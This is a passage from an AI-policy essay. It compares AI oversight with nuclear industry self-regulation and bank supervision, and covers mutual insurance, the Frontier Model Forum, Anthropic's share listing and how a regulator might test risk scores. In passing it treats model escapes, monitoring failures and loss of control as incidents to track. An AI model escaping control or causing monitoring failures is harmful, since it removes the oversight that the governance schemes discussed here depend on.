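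But AI developers compete for customers much more directly. In 1979 an American utility generally had a local monopoly, so it gained little when another utility's reactor closed. Suppose the leading AI developer has 40 percent of a $500 billion market, and an accident drives away all its customers. If the market shrinks by 20 percent, to $400 billion, and rivals take all of it, their sales rise from $300 billion to $400 billion. Their sales would fall only if the market shrank by more than 40 percent, the failed developer's share. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to prevent an accident that would destroy most of the industry's sales, but may profit from a smaller one.

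The careless companies may also be beyond an American club's reach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. The club could not send inspectors into DeepSeek, and people who run open-weight models at home would have no insurance for it to withdraw.

AI's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its members share information about threats and dangerous capabilities under an agreement announced in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The group does not send teams to inspect and rate its members. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agreement among frontier laboratories would not bind them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing models in use and ranks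 self-regulation by developers as the weakest, mainly because nobody independent verifies their claims, though it says an industry body with independent auditors might do better.

Compulsory insurance could supply the missing pressure. Trout would prefer developers to buy it from a single mutual insurer that they own together. As in the nuclear pool, each would then have a reason to care about the others' accidents, even if the public could tell the companies apart. Three Mile Island's operator had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer before the accident, which is some evidence that joint ownership matters. A mutual with so few members would still need a regulator able to stop a member that ignored the mutual's rules. A government that wanted an INPO for AI would have to make membership compulsory from the start, because nuclear operators joined INPO only after an accident frightened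 them.

### Where the banking analogy breaks down

Mehta names four ways AI differs from banking. The first is that AI has no balance sheet to audit. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its owners' money, so a bank that invents an asset must also invent a source for it, which gives auditors two chances to catch the lie. If the bank sells a loan, the loan leaves its books and appears on somebody else's. AI capability doesn't balance in this way, because a developer can copy a model without losing anything, and connecting a model to better tools can make it more capable. Chips are the main exception, since a chip can't run two jobs at full speed at the same time.

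The second difference is that markets constantly put a price on a bank's risk. Investors can buy insurance against a bank's failure to repay its debts. If that costs 2 percent of the debt each year, and investors would lose 60 percent in a default, the price implies a yearly chance of default of about

0.02 / 0.60 = 3.3 percent.

Supervisors can watch this figure change every day. It can be wrong, as it was in early 2007, when such insurance was very cheap shortly before the financial crisis. But nobody has even a poor equivalent for the chance that a developer loses control of a model.

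Cycles are also much shorter in AI than in finance. Lending booms usually build over years, and banks can get up to 12 months' notice before a countercyclical buffer rises. Developers now replace frontier models within months, so a requirement with a year's notice could take effect after the model that prompted it had been replaced. Regulators could partly address this by agreeing on automatic triggers in advance, as Mehta suggests, but they would have little time to notice a badly chosen trigger.

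Finally, AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can create money and lend it to a sound bank whose depositors are all withdrawing at once. Spare capacity could do a similar job when a model goes offline. But no authority has a comparable tool for undoing the spread of a dangerous model, so prevention has to be more reliable for AI than for banks. This is the most serious of the four differences, because better data would not remove it.

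### Does Anthropic's share price measure its safety?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Investors now price at least one frontier developer every trading day. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November, after the company announced its training delay.

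One morning's trading in a newly listed share is too little evidence to conclude that investors reward safety. The announcement followed a weekend of rumours that the company had found a way to defeat encryption, and Amodei's assurance that no incident had caused the delay may simply have relieved investors. They may also have expected the delay to please customers or ward off harsher regulation.

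A larger problem is that share prices barely respond to small chances of disaster. Take a company worth $1 trillion, with a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that would make its shares worthless and do $10 trillion of harm. If that chance doubles for the next ten years, the shareholders' expected loss rises by about

10 × 0.001 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

or 1 percent of the share price. That is a seventh of the rise on 30 November, and would be invisible among ordinary price movements. The expected harm to everyone else rises by about $100 billion, which the share price leaves out.

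Listing on a stock exchange forces a company to disclose more. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*) objects that the filing contains little about risks to the public, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus about those. This is a good idea, particularly if the law punishes false statements in the second prospectus as it does in the first.

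Shareholders who worried about safety would also have little power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in control through a special class of share. In Mowshowitz's reading, the filing also presents recursive self-improvement as something Anthropic must achieve to avoid losing to its rivals. Investors who accept that claim will reward speed.

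The listing therefore weakens Mehta's point about market pricing only slightly. A regulator could learn more from the price of catastrophe insurance, because an insurer does not share in the profits from moving faster. The market for that insurance barely exists, which is another argument for Trout's proposal.

### False assurance, or a first measurement

These differences lead to a dispute about whether borrowed ratios and tiers would do more harm than good. Mehta fairly states the objection that, without the conditions that make bank ratios work, a regulator may import only their appearance of rigour. A minister who hears that a model scored 0.78 on robustness, above a required 0.75, may be reassured even though nobody knows what either number means. Hacker and colleagues cite scholars who already criticise the AI Act's duties on systemic risk as "risk theatre". The danger is greatest if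 developers grade themselves, as they do under their voluntary commitments, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

Mehta replies that regulators will never have good measurements if they wait for them before requiring reports. Bank supervisors needed decades of reports before they could measure how closely banks were connected. On this view, the first AI scores are hypotheses for regulators to test in exercises and correct.

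Nuclear history offers evidence both for and against relying on numerical estimates of accident risk. In 1975 an American government study estimated the chances of various reactor accidents and compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. Reviewers found that the study had badly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, human error turned a small loss of coolant at Three Mile Island into a meltdown. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of danger, while regulators had concentrated on huge pipe breaks. Its estimate of the total risk deserved little trust, but its ranking of dangers was valuable, and regulators later made the method a standard tool.

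That suggests a regulator could use AI scores to guide inspections and let a bad score add requirements, but should not let a good score remove any. It should also check whether the scores predict incidents. Suppose it follows 20 models with high risk scores and 20 with low ones, all used in similar ways. If the first group has 50 escapes or monitoring failures in a year and the second has 8, the score has some predictive value. If the totals are 30 and 28, the regulator should replace the score.

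Such a check works only for failures that happen often, which may have different causes from catastrophes. On the day the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, managers were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that made anyone miss a day of work. The record was accurate, but it mostly reflected how well the crew avoided everyday injuries, and the managers could learn very little from it about the pressure in the well.
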